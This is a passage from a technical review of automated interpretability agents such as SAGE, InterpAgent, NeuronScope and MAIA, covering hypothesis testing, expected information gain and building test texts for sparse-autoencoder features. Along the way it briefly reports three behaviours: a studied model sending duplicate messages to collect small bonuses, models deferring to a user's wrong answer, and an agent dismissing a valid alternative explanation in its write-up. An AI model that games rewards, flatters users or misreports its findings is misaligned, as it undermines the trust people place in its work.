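The developers gave their highest ratings to the summaries, which did worst in the prediction test. A hypothesis can therefore sound useful to experts without helping anyone recognise the behaviour. Some hypotheses lowered the volunteers' accuracy. One about the use of foreign languages lowered it by 28 percentage points, and several of its excerpt pairs contained no foreign language. The best one, about dividing the map into spheres of influence, raised accuracy by 52 points. These figures are rough because the 277 answers were spread over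 18 hypotheses.

The short excerpts probably put the summaries at a disadvantage, since the summaries describe strategies that unfold over a whole game. The two lower percentages are also hard to interpret. The paper lists three examples each for summaries and single features, and none is significant by the usual standard, with p-values from 0.07 to 0.75. The 90% for grouped features has better support, as all three of its listed examples have p-values below 0.0001.

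The comparison also revealed two trends that nobody was looking for. One feature showed the model sending more and more duplicate messages, each of which earned a small bonus. Another showed it writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A plain text search confirmed both trends.

### SAGE, step by step

After SAGE writes its four hypotheses, it tests each separately. GPT-5, which plays every role in the published experiments, writes a text that should activate the feature strongly if the hypothesis is right. SAGE runs the text through the model under study, and GPT-5 compares the activation with the prediction, then chooses one of four transitions.

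| Transition | Result that leads to it | What SAGE does next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Strong activation, as predicted | Keeps the hypothesis for the final explanation |
| Reject | Repeated failures or contradictions | Drops the hypothesis |
| Refine | A partial match | Rewords the hypothesis and writes a new text |
| Refute | A direct contradiction | Keeps the hypothesis and writes a different text |

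Despite its name, "refute" does not discard a hypothesis, because a single text can fail through an accident of wording. But this also gives a wrong hypothesis another chance after clear evidence against it, and the decision depends on GPT-5's judgment rather than a fixed threshold.

The loop ends when SAGE has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or has reached its limit on turns. GPT-5 then reviews the evidence, checking that each hypothesis has had at least two or three tests and looking for contradictions. It can order a few more tests. After at most three such reviews, it combines the accepted hypotheses into a final explanation.

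In one published case, the one-shot label for a Qwen3-4B feature was English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" in its second test and "don't" in its tenth, and neither activated the feature. It concluded that the feature responds moderately to the ending of "can't", with occasional activation on nearby tokens. The one-shot label was too broad because the feature responded to only one of the contractions it covered.

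Another case shows why it helps to test texts that should not activate a feature. A Gemma 2 2B feature had a label about thread safety, which in programming means preventing two processes from changing the same data at once. SAGE found that the feature responded to locking code in several programming languages. The sentence "He turned the lock on the door" left it at its baseline, which counts against the hypothesis that it simply detects the word "lock". In GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, a feature with a label about land-based habitats and animals turned out to respond to the word "terrestrial" itself and fragments of it.

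Han and colleagues report that their method had higher generative accuracy than a one-shot baseline in all twelve layers they tested. Starting with 5, 10 or 15 hypotheses made little difference to how well the explanations predicted activations (0.648, 0.664 and 0.667). Beyond a certain number, the extra hypotheses mostly repeated the others.

SAGE keeps rival hypotheses, but its procedure does not require a test that separates them. Suppose one hypothesis is "n't" contractions in general and another is "can't" alone. A text containing "can't" could reasonably be used to test either hypothesis, and both would pass. SAGE found the right answer because it also happened to try "won't" and "don't".

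### Several explanations for one component

Sometimes more than one hypothesis survives because more than one is true. If SAGE accepts hypotheses that don't overlap, it reports them all and treats the feature as polysemantic. For one Qwen3-4B feature, it reported the word "amnesty" and a small set of words including "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". A method limited to one label would have had to omit one of these findings or cover both with a vague phrase.

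Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent ranks its hypotheses on seven measures and marks a feature as polysemantic if hypotheses with different meanings rank close together. For one Gemma 2 feature, the two leading hypotheses were code snippets and equations (average rank 2.29) and medical research terms (2.57). Further rounds of revision produced odd combinations, such as pharmacology and geometry, but no clear winner. A near-tie like this may mean either that the feature has two functions or that none of the hypotheses is any good, and the ranking alone isn't enough to determine which.

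*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) assumes from the start that a neuron may have several functions. GPT-4o first reads the exemplars and writes a broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue. It then splits this explanation into single conditions, each beginning "This neuron activates when". An embedding model turns the conditions into vectors, placing those with similar meanings close together, and a clustering algorithm groups them. The condition nearest the centre of each cluster becomes a separate explanation.

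In the last step, refinement, NeuronScope gives GPT-4o the earlier versions of an explanation with their simulation scores, has it write eight new candidates, and keeps the best. It repeats this up to five times. Refinement raised the score by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in all twelve layers tested, across three models. The neurons had between two and six explanations each on average.

NeuronScope rewords its explanations until they score better on existing texts. It never writes new inputs for the neuron, so it can't check a boundary that those texts don't cover. For one Llama 3.1 8B neuron it gave three explanations: the name "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution or event, and any populated place in the world. Each explanation includes the one before it, so they look more like three guesses at one function than descriptions of three functions. Two new inputs could show which guess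 is right. "Corvallis", a university town, would show whether the neuron activates without "Rolla", and an obscure village would show whether any populated place activates it.

Clustering can also lose a function. For another neuron in the same layer, GPT-4o's first explanation concerned words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". The six final explanations covered comment symbols, plus signs and broken code but left out calculation, even though no experiment had ruled it out.

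### Expected information gain

Choosing between "Corvallis" and the village is a matter of how much each would reveal, and expected information gain (EIG) puts a number on this. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) traces the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley. It starts from the agent's uncertainty over its hypotheses, measured as entropy in bits:

$$H(p) = -\sum_h p(h)\log_2 p(h)$$

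Here $p(h)$ is the probability that the agent gives to hypothesis $h$. The expected information gain of an input $x$ is the current entropy minus the average entropy after seeing the outcome $o$:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(p) - \sum_o P(o \mid x)\, H(p(\cdot \mid o, x)), \qquad P(o \mid x) = \sum_h p(h)\, P(o \mid h, x)$$

Suppose a neuron responds either to ground vehicles or to all vehicles, and the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%. The entropy is 1 bit. Both hypotheses predict that "car" will activate the neuron, so testing it leaves the agent just as uncertain, and the information gain is 0 bits. The hypotheses make different predictions for "helicopter", so either result eliminates one of them. The entropy then falls to zero, and the gain is 1 bit.

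Real outcomes are less certain. If "helicopter" activates the neuron 90% of the time under "all vehicles" and 10% of the time under "ground vehicles", one test leaves the agent 90% sure of one hypothesis. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits.

If we add a third hypothesis, road vehicles, and give each hypothesis a probability of one third, the entropy is 1.58 bits. The predictions in the table are again free of noise.

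| Input | Road vehicles | Ground vehicles | All vehicles | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | active | active | active | 0 |
| train | inactive | active | active | 0.92 |
| helicopter | inactive | inactive | active | 0.92 |
| motorway | inactive | inactive | inactive | 0 |

Testing "train" and "helicopter" answers the question only if the agent uses both results, which GPT-4 failed to do in the road transport run.

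The last row shows a weakness of the measure, which accounts only for the hypotheses on the agent's list. All three predict that "motorway" will have no effect, so its expected gain is zero. But if the neuron responds to road transport in general, testing "motorway" would show that all three are too narrow. An agent that relies on this measure also needs some tests that its current hypotheses give it no reason to run.

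### Whether agents calculate it

No published interpretability agent seems to compute expected information gain. SAGE prompts GPT-5 to choose the test. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent writes matching and non-matching texts for each hypothesis and ranks the hypotheses by their scores, so a hypothesis can rank first even if it and the runner-up make the same prediction for every text. DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output* (2026), checks which measures its current explanation fails and picks a tool to address the weakness. The agent in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) writes probe texts and decides how to revise them as it searches for the feature that matches a given concept.

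The calculation is hard to apply to a neuron. It requires a probability for each hypothesis and a prediction of how the neuron would respond to each input under each hypothesis, and there are far too many possible inputs to score them all. Systems in other fields avoid scoring every possible test by having a language model propose a short list. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) scores such a list by expected information gain. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does the same in an animal-guessing game, where it scores up to fifteen candidate yes/no questions per turn.

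Some systems do not let the language model choose the next test. *HESP* (2026), which investigates security alerts, runs the test with the highest ratio of expected gain to cost, whatever the model proposed. By contrast, a prompt in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gives the agent the formula for expected gain and tells it to choose the action with the highest value, but the agent estimates the gain only by reasoning in words.

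An agent can also look directly for experiments on which hypotheses disagree, without calculating the expected information in bits. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) does this for theories of how people choose between products with several expert ratings, where each theory is a short program. An agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro designs an experiment for which two theories predict different choices, and the system simulates both to confirm the difference before collecting data.

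One trial run tested the theory that people follow the most reliable expert against the theory that they count the experts on each side. The simulated participants' choices fell between the two predictions. The agent concluded that both theories were wrong and proposed that people add up the ratings, giving more weight to reliable experts, which was how the simulated participants had been programmed. An interpretability agent could do something similar if it wrote each hypothesis as a program that predicts activations, although predicting a neuron's response to free text is harder than predicting a choice between two products.

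There is some evidence that language models choose poor tests when nothing calculates the information gain for them. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), players see scenes made of coloured blocks, learn which ones obey a hidden rule, and build new scenes to work out the rule. Scenes that a purpose-built program chose to separate candidate rules provided 0.54 bits of information each on average, compared with 0.39 for random scenes. Three agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra, set to low reasoning effort, all averaged less than 0.25 bits per scene, partly because they often repeated earlier scenes.

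One of these agents used its own probabilities over hypotheses to choose among ten candidate scenes, but it did not consistently do better than an agent that just wrote a scene. The calculation can't make up for a poor list of candidates or hypotheses. Stronger models may need less help. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) measured information gain in a geographical guessing game and found that larger models asked more informative questions, especially when they reasoned before asking.

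### Testing only expected successes

People often choose a poor test by picking an input that their current hypothesis predicts will work. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many people guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and try 8-10-12, then 20-22-24. The answer is yes every time, because the rule is any three increasing numbers. A triple that breaks the guess, such as 1-2-3, would also get a yes, which would reveal the mistake.

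Only six of the 29 participants got the rule right at their first announcement. Jhaveri and colleagues recount that those six had made 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others. Psychologists use the term "confirmation bias" for the tendency to seek support for a belief.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied in 1987 that testing expected successes, which they called positive testing, is often a sound strategy. In Wason's task, the guess is narrower than the rule, so every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, and positive tests can never fail. But a positive test can refute a guess that is broader than the rule. SAGE's tests of "won't" and "don't" were positive tests that exposed the error in the "n't" hypothesis.

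Positive tests are also efficient when activations are rare, as they are for most SAE features. Suppose that a feature activates on 10 words out of 100,000, and that its label also covers 10 words, only 5 of which activate the feature. A random word from the label has a 50% chance of exposing a mistake, compared with about 1 in 20,000 for a random word from outside it. But the five words that the label misses are all outside it, and random search would rarely find them. An agent has to choose those tests carefully, for example by trying words that are similar in spelling or meaning to ones that are known to activate the feature.

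One-shot labels need both positive and negative tests. The GPT-2 XL labels that Huang and colleagues examined predicted many activations that did not occur and missed half of those that did. An agent that tested only inputs where the label predicts activation would correct only the first fault.

### How strong the habit is in recent models

In the eleven models that Jhaveri and colleagues tested, Wason's ratio ranged from 0.14 (Qwen3-32B with reasoning on) to 0.72 (Qwen3-14B with reasoning off). Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio was 0.66. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often, but Qwen3-32B found fewer rules with reasoning off than with it on (33% against 41%), even though its ratio was higher (0.50 against 0.14).

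Prompting the reasoning version to consider opposites raised its ratio to 0.54 and its success rate to 61%. The rules in this study were mostly broad, as in Wason's original study, so positive tests had little chance of exposing an error. The prompt may help less when a feature's label is too broad.

Newer models differ widely in how they handle a wrong hypothesis from someone else. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models questions about fictional people and events, with a small set of documents to search. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. This lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four other models lost between 15 and 34 points. Xiao and Yu detected no loss for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Claude Fable 5 could not be compared because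 of missing responses.

The two models' errors arose at different stages. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches found evidence against the user's suggested answer 55.5 points less often. This may be partly because a keyword search that includes the wrong name returns documents about that name. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the contrary evidence, but in 45% of those cases it seems to have given the user's answer anyway. Deference to the user could explain some of this. When the models wrote their own starting hypothesis, the effects were smaller and less consistent. These results suggest that starting an interpretability agent from a public label may be riskier than starting it from the exemplars, although nobody seems to have tested this on features.

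An agent can also raise an alternative explanation without taking it seriously. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro tested a claim about detecting slips on data it had generated itself. It reported that no model exceeded 85% accuracy and that the claim was false. In its write-up, it raised the possibility that the artificial data were harder than real data but dismissed this for irrelevant reasons, even though accuracy had reached 100% on an earlier version of the data with larger slips.

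Telling models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis has mixed effects. When Xiao and Yu did this, Qwen3-Next opened such evidence more often and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points although it opened hardly any more contrary evidence, so the instruction seems to have changed how the model weighed what it read. MiniMax M2.5 opened more contrary evidence, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

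## Building test sets in text

Most experiments on a language-model feature consist of writing text and measuring how strongly the feature responds to it. A poorly chosen set of texts can lead researchers to accept a wrong hypothesis or reject a correct one.

### Four kinds of test text

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent for SAE features on top of Delphi and gave it a tool that writes four kinds of test text. Expected positives should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right, and expected negatives should not. The texts in a matched pair differ only in the element that matters under the hypothesis. Break tests are attempts to make the hypothesis fail.

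The agent had to find out whether one feature of Gemma 2 2B responded to the word "video" or to recordings used as evidence. It wrote sentences about music videos as negative examples, and the results suggested that the feature responded to recorded evidence. The invented sentences below illustrate all four kinds of test for the same feature.

| Kind | Text | "Recorded evidence" predicts | The opposite result would suggest |
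|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | CCTV footage showed the driver running a red light. | active | The label is wrong or too broad |
| Negative | The band shot its music video in Lisbon. | inactive | The feature responds to video in general |
| Matched pair | The video shows the suspect leaving the bank. / The video shows the singer leaving the bank. | active / inactive | The legal setting makes no difference |
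| Break test | The tape of the phone call proved that he had lied. | active | The feature needs pictures as well as sound |
| Break test | She recorded a video about the evidence for dark matter. | inactive | The feature responds to the separate words |

As in Wason's task, a label that is too narrow can pass every positive test, and easy negatives may not reveal the error. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron for pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An agent that tested the label "dog" with the dogs as positives and the three wild animals as negatives would get a perfect score, because it left out the cat, the only picture that would show the label is wrong.

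Matched pairs help because texts differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the hypothesis. If activations have variance $\sigma^2$ and the two texts in a pair have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{Var}(a_1 - a_2) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

At $\rho = 0.8$, the variance is a fifth of what it would be for two unrelated texts, so one pair gives about as much information as five unmatched comparisons. Activation patching uses similar pairs of prompts. But a one-word change can alter more than one thing. Replacing "suspect" with "singer" removes the reference to crime and adds one to show business, so an agent needs several pairs with different substitutions.

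### Sampling the whole range of activations

Before writing tests, an agent needs to see how the feature behaves on natural text, but the exemplars show only its strongest activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that more than 98% of activations are weaker than the top examples and look much noisier. Their agent therefore also draws examples from several bands of activation strength, along with random texts and texts that are similar in meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that a neuron's activations for different concepts cluster around different averages, so moderate activations may reflect a concept that never appears among the strongest.

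Sampling by band makes rare, strong activations look more common than they are, and the agent has to correct for this. Suppose that a label fits 95% of the texts in the top 2% of activations and 40% of the rest. Ten texts from each band would give an average of about 68%, but the label really fits only 41% of activating texts. Importance sampling corrects the estimate by weighting each text:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, y_i$$

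Here $y_i$ is 1 if the label fits text $x_i$ and 0 otherwise, $p$ is how common texts like $x_i$ really are, and $q$ is how often the agent samples them. In the example, a text from the top band has a weight of 0.04 and any other text has a weight of 1.96. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) used importance sampling to choose which images to show human raters, which cost about 30 times less than uniform sampling.

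The simulation score takes half its texts from those with the highest activations and half at random, which mostly skips the middle of the activation range. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested this kind of sampling by doubling the number of inputs that a correct label covers, with the additions chosen at random. A good score should then fall. The correlation between label and activation fell for nearly all units under uniform sampling, but for only 60% when half of the inputs came from the top 0.2% of activations and half were random.

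### Twelve positives and twelve controls

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, InterpAgent, writes 12 expected positives and 12 matched controls for each hypothesis and measures the feature's activation on each text. An appendix divides the 24 texts into positives, negatives, edge cases and adversarial cases, which correspond only roughly to the four kinds above.

These texts feed into the seven measures that InterpAgent uses to rank hypotheses. One is detection $F_1$, calculated on five activating and five non-activating texts. Two others have the same form:

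$$\frac{\bar{c}^{+} - \bar{c}^{-} + 1}{2}$$

For one of them, $c$ is a language model's rating of how well a text fits the hypothesis. For the other, it is the similarity between the text and the hypothesis according to an embedding model. The plus and minus signs stand for activating texts and controls, and a score of 0.5 means no difference. With $n$ texts in each group, two more measures compare the activations $a$ directly:

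$$t = \frac{\bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-}}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/n}}, \qquad d = \frac{\bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-}}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

The first gives a p-value from Welch's t-test, and the second is Cohen's $d$, the difference in means in units of the standard deviation $s$. The last two measures are a fuzzing score and a language model's rating of the hypothesis against up to ten exemplars. InterpAgent ranks the hypotheses on each measure and averages the ranks.

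Welch's test treats the two groups as independent, so it makes no use of the matching. For the fuzzing score, InterpAgent highlights one or two random tokens in an activating text and asks a language model whether they caused the activation. If the label is precise, the correct answer will often be no, which lowers the label's score.

The measures can also be very noisy. One feature had a one-shot label about knowledge and understanding of technology, with $d = 0$. InterpAgent identified the activating texts as informal French, and its best revision reached $d = 2.53$. Two other revisions described informal French syntax and colloquial language in discussions of technology, in almost identical words. Both had a detection $F_1$ of 1.00, but one had $d = 1.39$ and the other $d = -0.72$, meaning its expected positives activated the feature less than its controls. Labels this similar can hardly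 differ so much in quality, so the difference probably came from the particular test texts.

### From labelled groups to features

InterpAgent's other dataset builder, FeatureFinder, runs the search for features that separate groups of prompts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish ones. It records the activation $A_{ij}$ of every feature $j$ on every prompt $i$, normalises the values for each prompt and takes logarithms, because a few activations are far larger than the rest. For each group $g$ and each feature, it then runs a rank-sum test, which is based on

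$$U = \sum_{i \in g}\ \sum_{k \notin g} \left( \mathbf{1}[A_{ij} > A_{kj}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[A_{ij} = A_{kj}] \right)$$

The statistic $U$ counts the pairs in which the prompt from the group has the higher activation. Dividing $U$ by the total number of pairs gives the probability that a random prompt from the group has a higher activation than a random prompt from outside it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither set of prompts tends to have higher activations. Because only the order of the activations matters, a few huge ones cannot determine the result.

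Testing thousands of features produces false alarms. With 16,000 features and a p-value cut-off of 0.001, about 16 would pass even if none of them separated the groups. FeatureFinder uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It keeps the first $k$ features, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among them to about $q$. With 16,000 features and $q = 0.001$, it can keep 100 features only if the hundredth-smallest p-value is no higher than 0.00000625.

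Large samples create a different problem, since even a small difference becomes statistically significant. If 500 of 10,000 prompts are in one language, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation has a p-value of roughly 0.00000005 in an ordinary t-test. FeatureFinder therefore also requires a Cohen's $d$ above 0.3, a log-fold change (the logarithm of the ratio between the groups' activations) above 0.5 and a test score above 2. A language model then screens the candidates for relevance and specificity. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, this screening removed almost all the candidates for language features.

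| Language family | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Semitic | 6 of 3,394 | 0.2% |
| Romance | 18 of 2,453 | 0.7% |
| East Asian | 7 of 1,182 | 0.6% |
| Germanic | 30 of 753 | 4.0% |
| Slavic | 8 of 571 | 1.4% |

Only 69 of 8,353 candidates remained, so the language model's judgment affected the final list far more than the p-values did. For the other two subjects, coding and maths, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando searched layers 0, 8 and 11. They kept three features for each subject at layer 0, two coding features and one maths feature at layer 8, and none at layer 11.

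The surviving features activated more strongly on prompts from their own category than on random controls, with p-values below 0.0001. This is independent evidence only if the prompts were not the ones used to select the features, since selection would guarantee a difference on those.

The paper also describes the compared groups in two ways, as the labelled groups in the main text and as clusters in the appendix. An algorithm forms the clusters by linking each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours. They matched the languages only loosely, scoring 0.315 for 20 languages with 500 prompts each, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a smaller run with 17 languages and 200 prompts each, the default settings produced 271 clusters and a score of 0.024. A feature that marks one of these clusters could easily be responding to a topic rather than a language.

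### Breaking features that separate two groups

Even with correct labels, two groups of text usually differ in several ways. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, found that SAE features can respond to shortcuts in the datasets. A feature that seems to detect malice may only detect which dataset a prompt came from.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this happens with features for reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest Cohen's $d$ between step-by-step solutions and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into the web text. In the main experiments, the insertion alone noticeably raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. For Gemma 2 2B, the share was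 56% with one dataset and 43% with the other.

Gemini 3 Pro then searched for counterexamples to each feature that passed. It read the feature's exemplars and proposed what the feature might be detecting. In each round, it wrote five texts that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases meant to keep the reasoning but remove the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than a twentieth of that maximum. The search ended after three counterexamples of each kind or after ten rounds.

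None of the 248 features in the main experiments passed the tests. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

A search like this can prove that exceptions exist without showing how common they are. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, an agent that made 50 attempts would have an 89% chance of finding at least three counterexamples. In practice, three-quarters of the features needed no more than two rounds, so the counterexamples were not hard to find. The paraphrases are weaker evidence because Ma and colleagues accepted them based on activation alone, so a paraphrase that had lost part of the reasoning would also have counted.

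### How many texts are enough

A small test set can make a useless hypothesis look good. Suppose that half the texts should activate the feature and an agent guesses which ones. The probability of getting at least $k$ of $n$ texts right is

$$P(X \ge k) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}$$

The probability of getting at least eight of ten texts right by coin flip is $(45+10+1)/1024$, or 5.5%. If the agent tries five independent worthless hypotheses, the probability that at least one scores this well is $1-(1-0.055)^5$, or about 24%. Using more texts quickly reduces this risk.

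| Texts | Needed for at least 80% | Chance for one worthless hypothesis | Chance for at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 24% |
| 16 | 13 | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| 24 | 20 | 0.08% | 0.4% |

InterpAgent uses 24 texts by default, with a target of 80% accuracy, which a guesser would almost never reach. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando seem to have used only 16 texts per neuron when they applied the agent to a small model trained on Python code, since the accuracies they list (0.688, 0.750, 0.875, 0.938 and 1) are all multiples of one-sixteenth. They count any neuron above 50% as better than chance, but a guesser has a 10.5% chance of matching or beating the lowest of these scores, 11 out of 16.

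Choosing between two reasonable hypotheses takes more texts than ruling out a guess. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about eight percentage points for an accuracy of 80% on 24 texts. A hypothesis with 20 correct predictions is therefore not clearly better than one with 18.

Picking the best of several noisy scores also favours the group with more candidates. InterpAgent ranks one starting label against up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a revision came first for 79% of features.

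### Separate texts for revising and scoring

An agent cannot fairly test a hypothesis on texts it has already used to revise that hypothesis. Suppose a label is right on 18 of 24 texts, and the agent adds an exception for each of the six mistakes. The new label scores 24 out of 24 on the same texts, although it has not predicted anything new. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng therefore recommend scoring an explanation on data that does not overlap with the data used to write it. An agent can follow this rule by setting some texts aside at the start and using them only once, after the last revision. If it revises the label again after seeing the result, it needs another set of unused texts.

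InterpAgent only partly follows the rule. It writes new texts in every round, so each revision is tested on some texts that did not shape it. But it is instructed to take the first hypothesis from Neuronpedia's examples where possible, and its ranking tool also uses examples from Neuronpedia, so a hypothesis can score well for describing the evidence it came from.

Writing separate texts for each hypothesis also gives narrower labels an easier test. An agent testing "dog" writes about dogs, while an agent testing "pet" writes about dogs, cats and hamsters. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found that tests based on generated inputs tend to favour labels that are too specific, because the inputs cover only part of what activates the unit. One remedy, which Huang and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL, is to measure precision on generated text and recall on natural text. Another would be to pool the texts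 and test each hypothesis's predictions on all of them.

### When a positive fails to activate the feature

If a text that should activate a feature doesn't, the feature's label may be wrong. He et al. describe a feature with a public label about third-person singular verbs. Texts written from that label failed to activate the feature because it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The text may also fail to express the concept. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn concept descriptions into instructions for another model, which sometimes refused because it could not express the concept. An agent that looks only at the activation cannot tell these cases apart, so someone or something must also check the text.

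The feature itself can also be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this without labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activate a feature and asked for ten more like them. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding the feature's label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

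In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the features tested were fairly sensitive. Of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this work as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but 82 is only 6% of the 1,347. Some of the 82 may be chance results, since a feature that really activates on 80% of such texts would activate on half or fewer in 3% of tests. The 23 lowest scores are much too low to explain this way.

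To check the generated texts, Tian and colleagues took 62 that had failed to activate their feature, mixed them with real examples and unrelated texts, and had people rate them all without knowing which was which. The raters found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. In most of these cases, then, the feature had failed to respond to a suitable text. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature for mathematics might not activate on algebra if algebra has its own feature.

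Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. With the larger SAEs, an agent should therefore expect about one in seven good positives not to activate the feature, even if the feature's label is perfect. The true failure rate could be higher, because Tian and colleagues left out 79% of the features they sampled from the million-feature SAEs. These features were either rare or often stopped activating when the text was shortened.

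### Faults in generated text

Language models tend to repeat themselves. Tian and colleagues found that 28% of pairs of generated texts shared a run of at least two tokens, compared with 18% of pairs of real examples. Long shared passages were only slightly more common than in real text. Still, similar texts provide less evidence than their number suggests. If each pair of $n$ texts has correlation $\rho$, they are worth about

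$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twelve positives with a correlation of 0.2 are worth fewer than four. Tian and colleagues got more varied texts by asking for all ten at once than by asking for one at a time.

Differences in text length can also distort a comparison. Suppose a feature activates on one token in 200 for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. A text of 20 tokens then has a 10% chance of activating it somewhere, and a text of 60 tokens has a 26% chance. If the positives are longer than the controls, the comparison will seem to confirm almost any hypothesis. Ma and colleagues avoided this by cutting all their texts to 64 tokens.

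Topic and authorship are harder to control. For *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a large public collection of generated texts, with examples for 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels at each of four layers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives by answering instructions that suited the concept. The model under study, a version of Gemma 2, wrote the ordinary negatives by answering instructions of all kinds. The positives and negatives therefore differ in author and often in subject, as well as in the concept. For the evaluation, Wu and colleagues added harder negatives that use a related word in a different sense, such as "bank" in the sense of a river bank for a concept about money.

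Wu and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting the concepts. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random positive above a random negative, which equals $U$ divided by the number of pairs. A classifier that only counted words averaged 0.914, close to the best method's 0.942. They note that this classifier exploits statistical biases in generated text. Word counts are also legitimate evidence for some concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so these biases don't account for all of its score.

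The SAE features whose labels were used to generate the texts scored only 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead chose whichever feature best separated the training examples, the score rose to 0.917. Many of the texts therefore seem to fit a different feature better than the one whose label was used to generate them.

Later work has reused this collection along with its faults, including *MetaSteer* in September 2026. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) points out that AxBench takes its maths instructions for training from maths problems but tests steering on general requests. Methods that learn from the training set may do badly on the test for that reason alone.

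An agent could use the word-counting classifier to check its own test sets. If the hypothesis is not about particular words, but word counts alone can separate new positives from new controls, the two groups differ in a way the agent did not intend. It could then rewrite the controls using the same instructions, model and length before measuring any activations.

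## Building test images

An agent studying a language model can change one word of a sentence without changing the rest. An agent studying a vision model has less control, because it has to describe the picture it wants to an image generator, which fills in details the description leaves open, such as the lighting and background. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced MAIA in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. They believe it was the first agent to interpret vision models with tools of this kind.

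### How MAIA tests a neuron

MAIA is built on GPT-4V, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The prompt contains the documentation for a small library of Python functions, followed by a task such as describing one neuron. GPT-4V writes a short program that calls these functions, the system runs it, and GPT-4V reads the results before writing the next program.

One function takes a list of images and returns the neuron's highest activation on each, along with a copy of the image that highlights the regions where the neuron was most active. MAIA often begins with another function, which fetches the 15 exemplars from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. MAIA can also create new images by prompting the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and can use a second model, InstructPix2Pix, to edit a single element of a picture.

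In one of the paper's experiments, MAIA tested a neuron's response to bowties by generating images of a bowtie on a pet and on a child. Both images should activate the neuron if it responds to bowties in general. If only the pet image does, the label "bowtie" is too broad. The program below is an invented example of how MAIA could run this test and add two edits.

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
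    prompts = ["a dog wearing a bowtie", "a child wearing a bowtie"]
    edits = ["replace the bowtie with a plain collar",
             "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt"]
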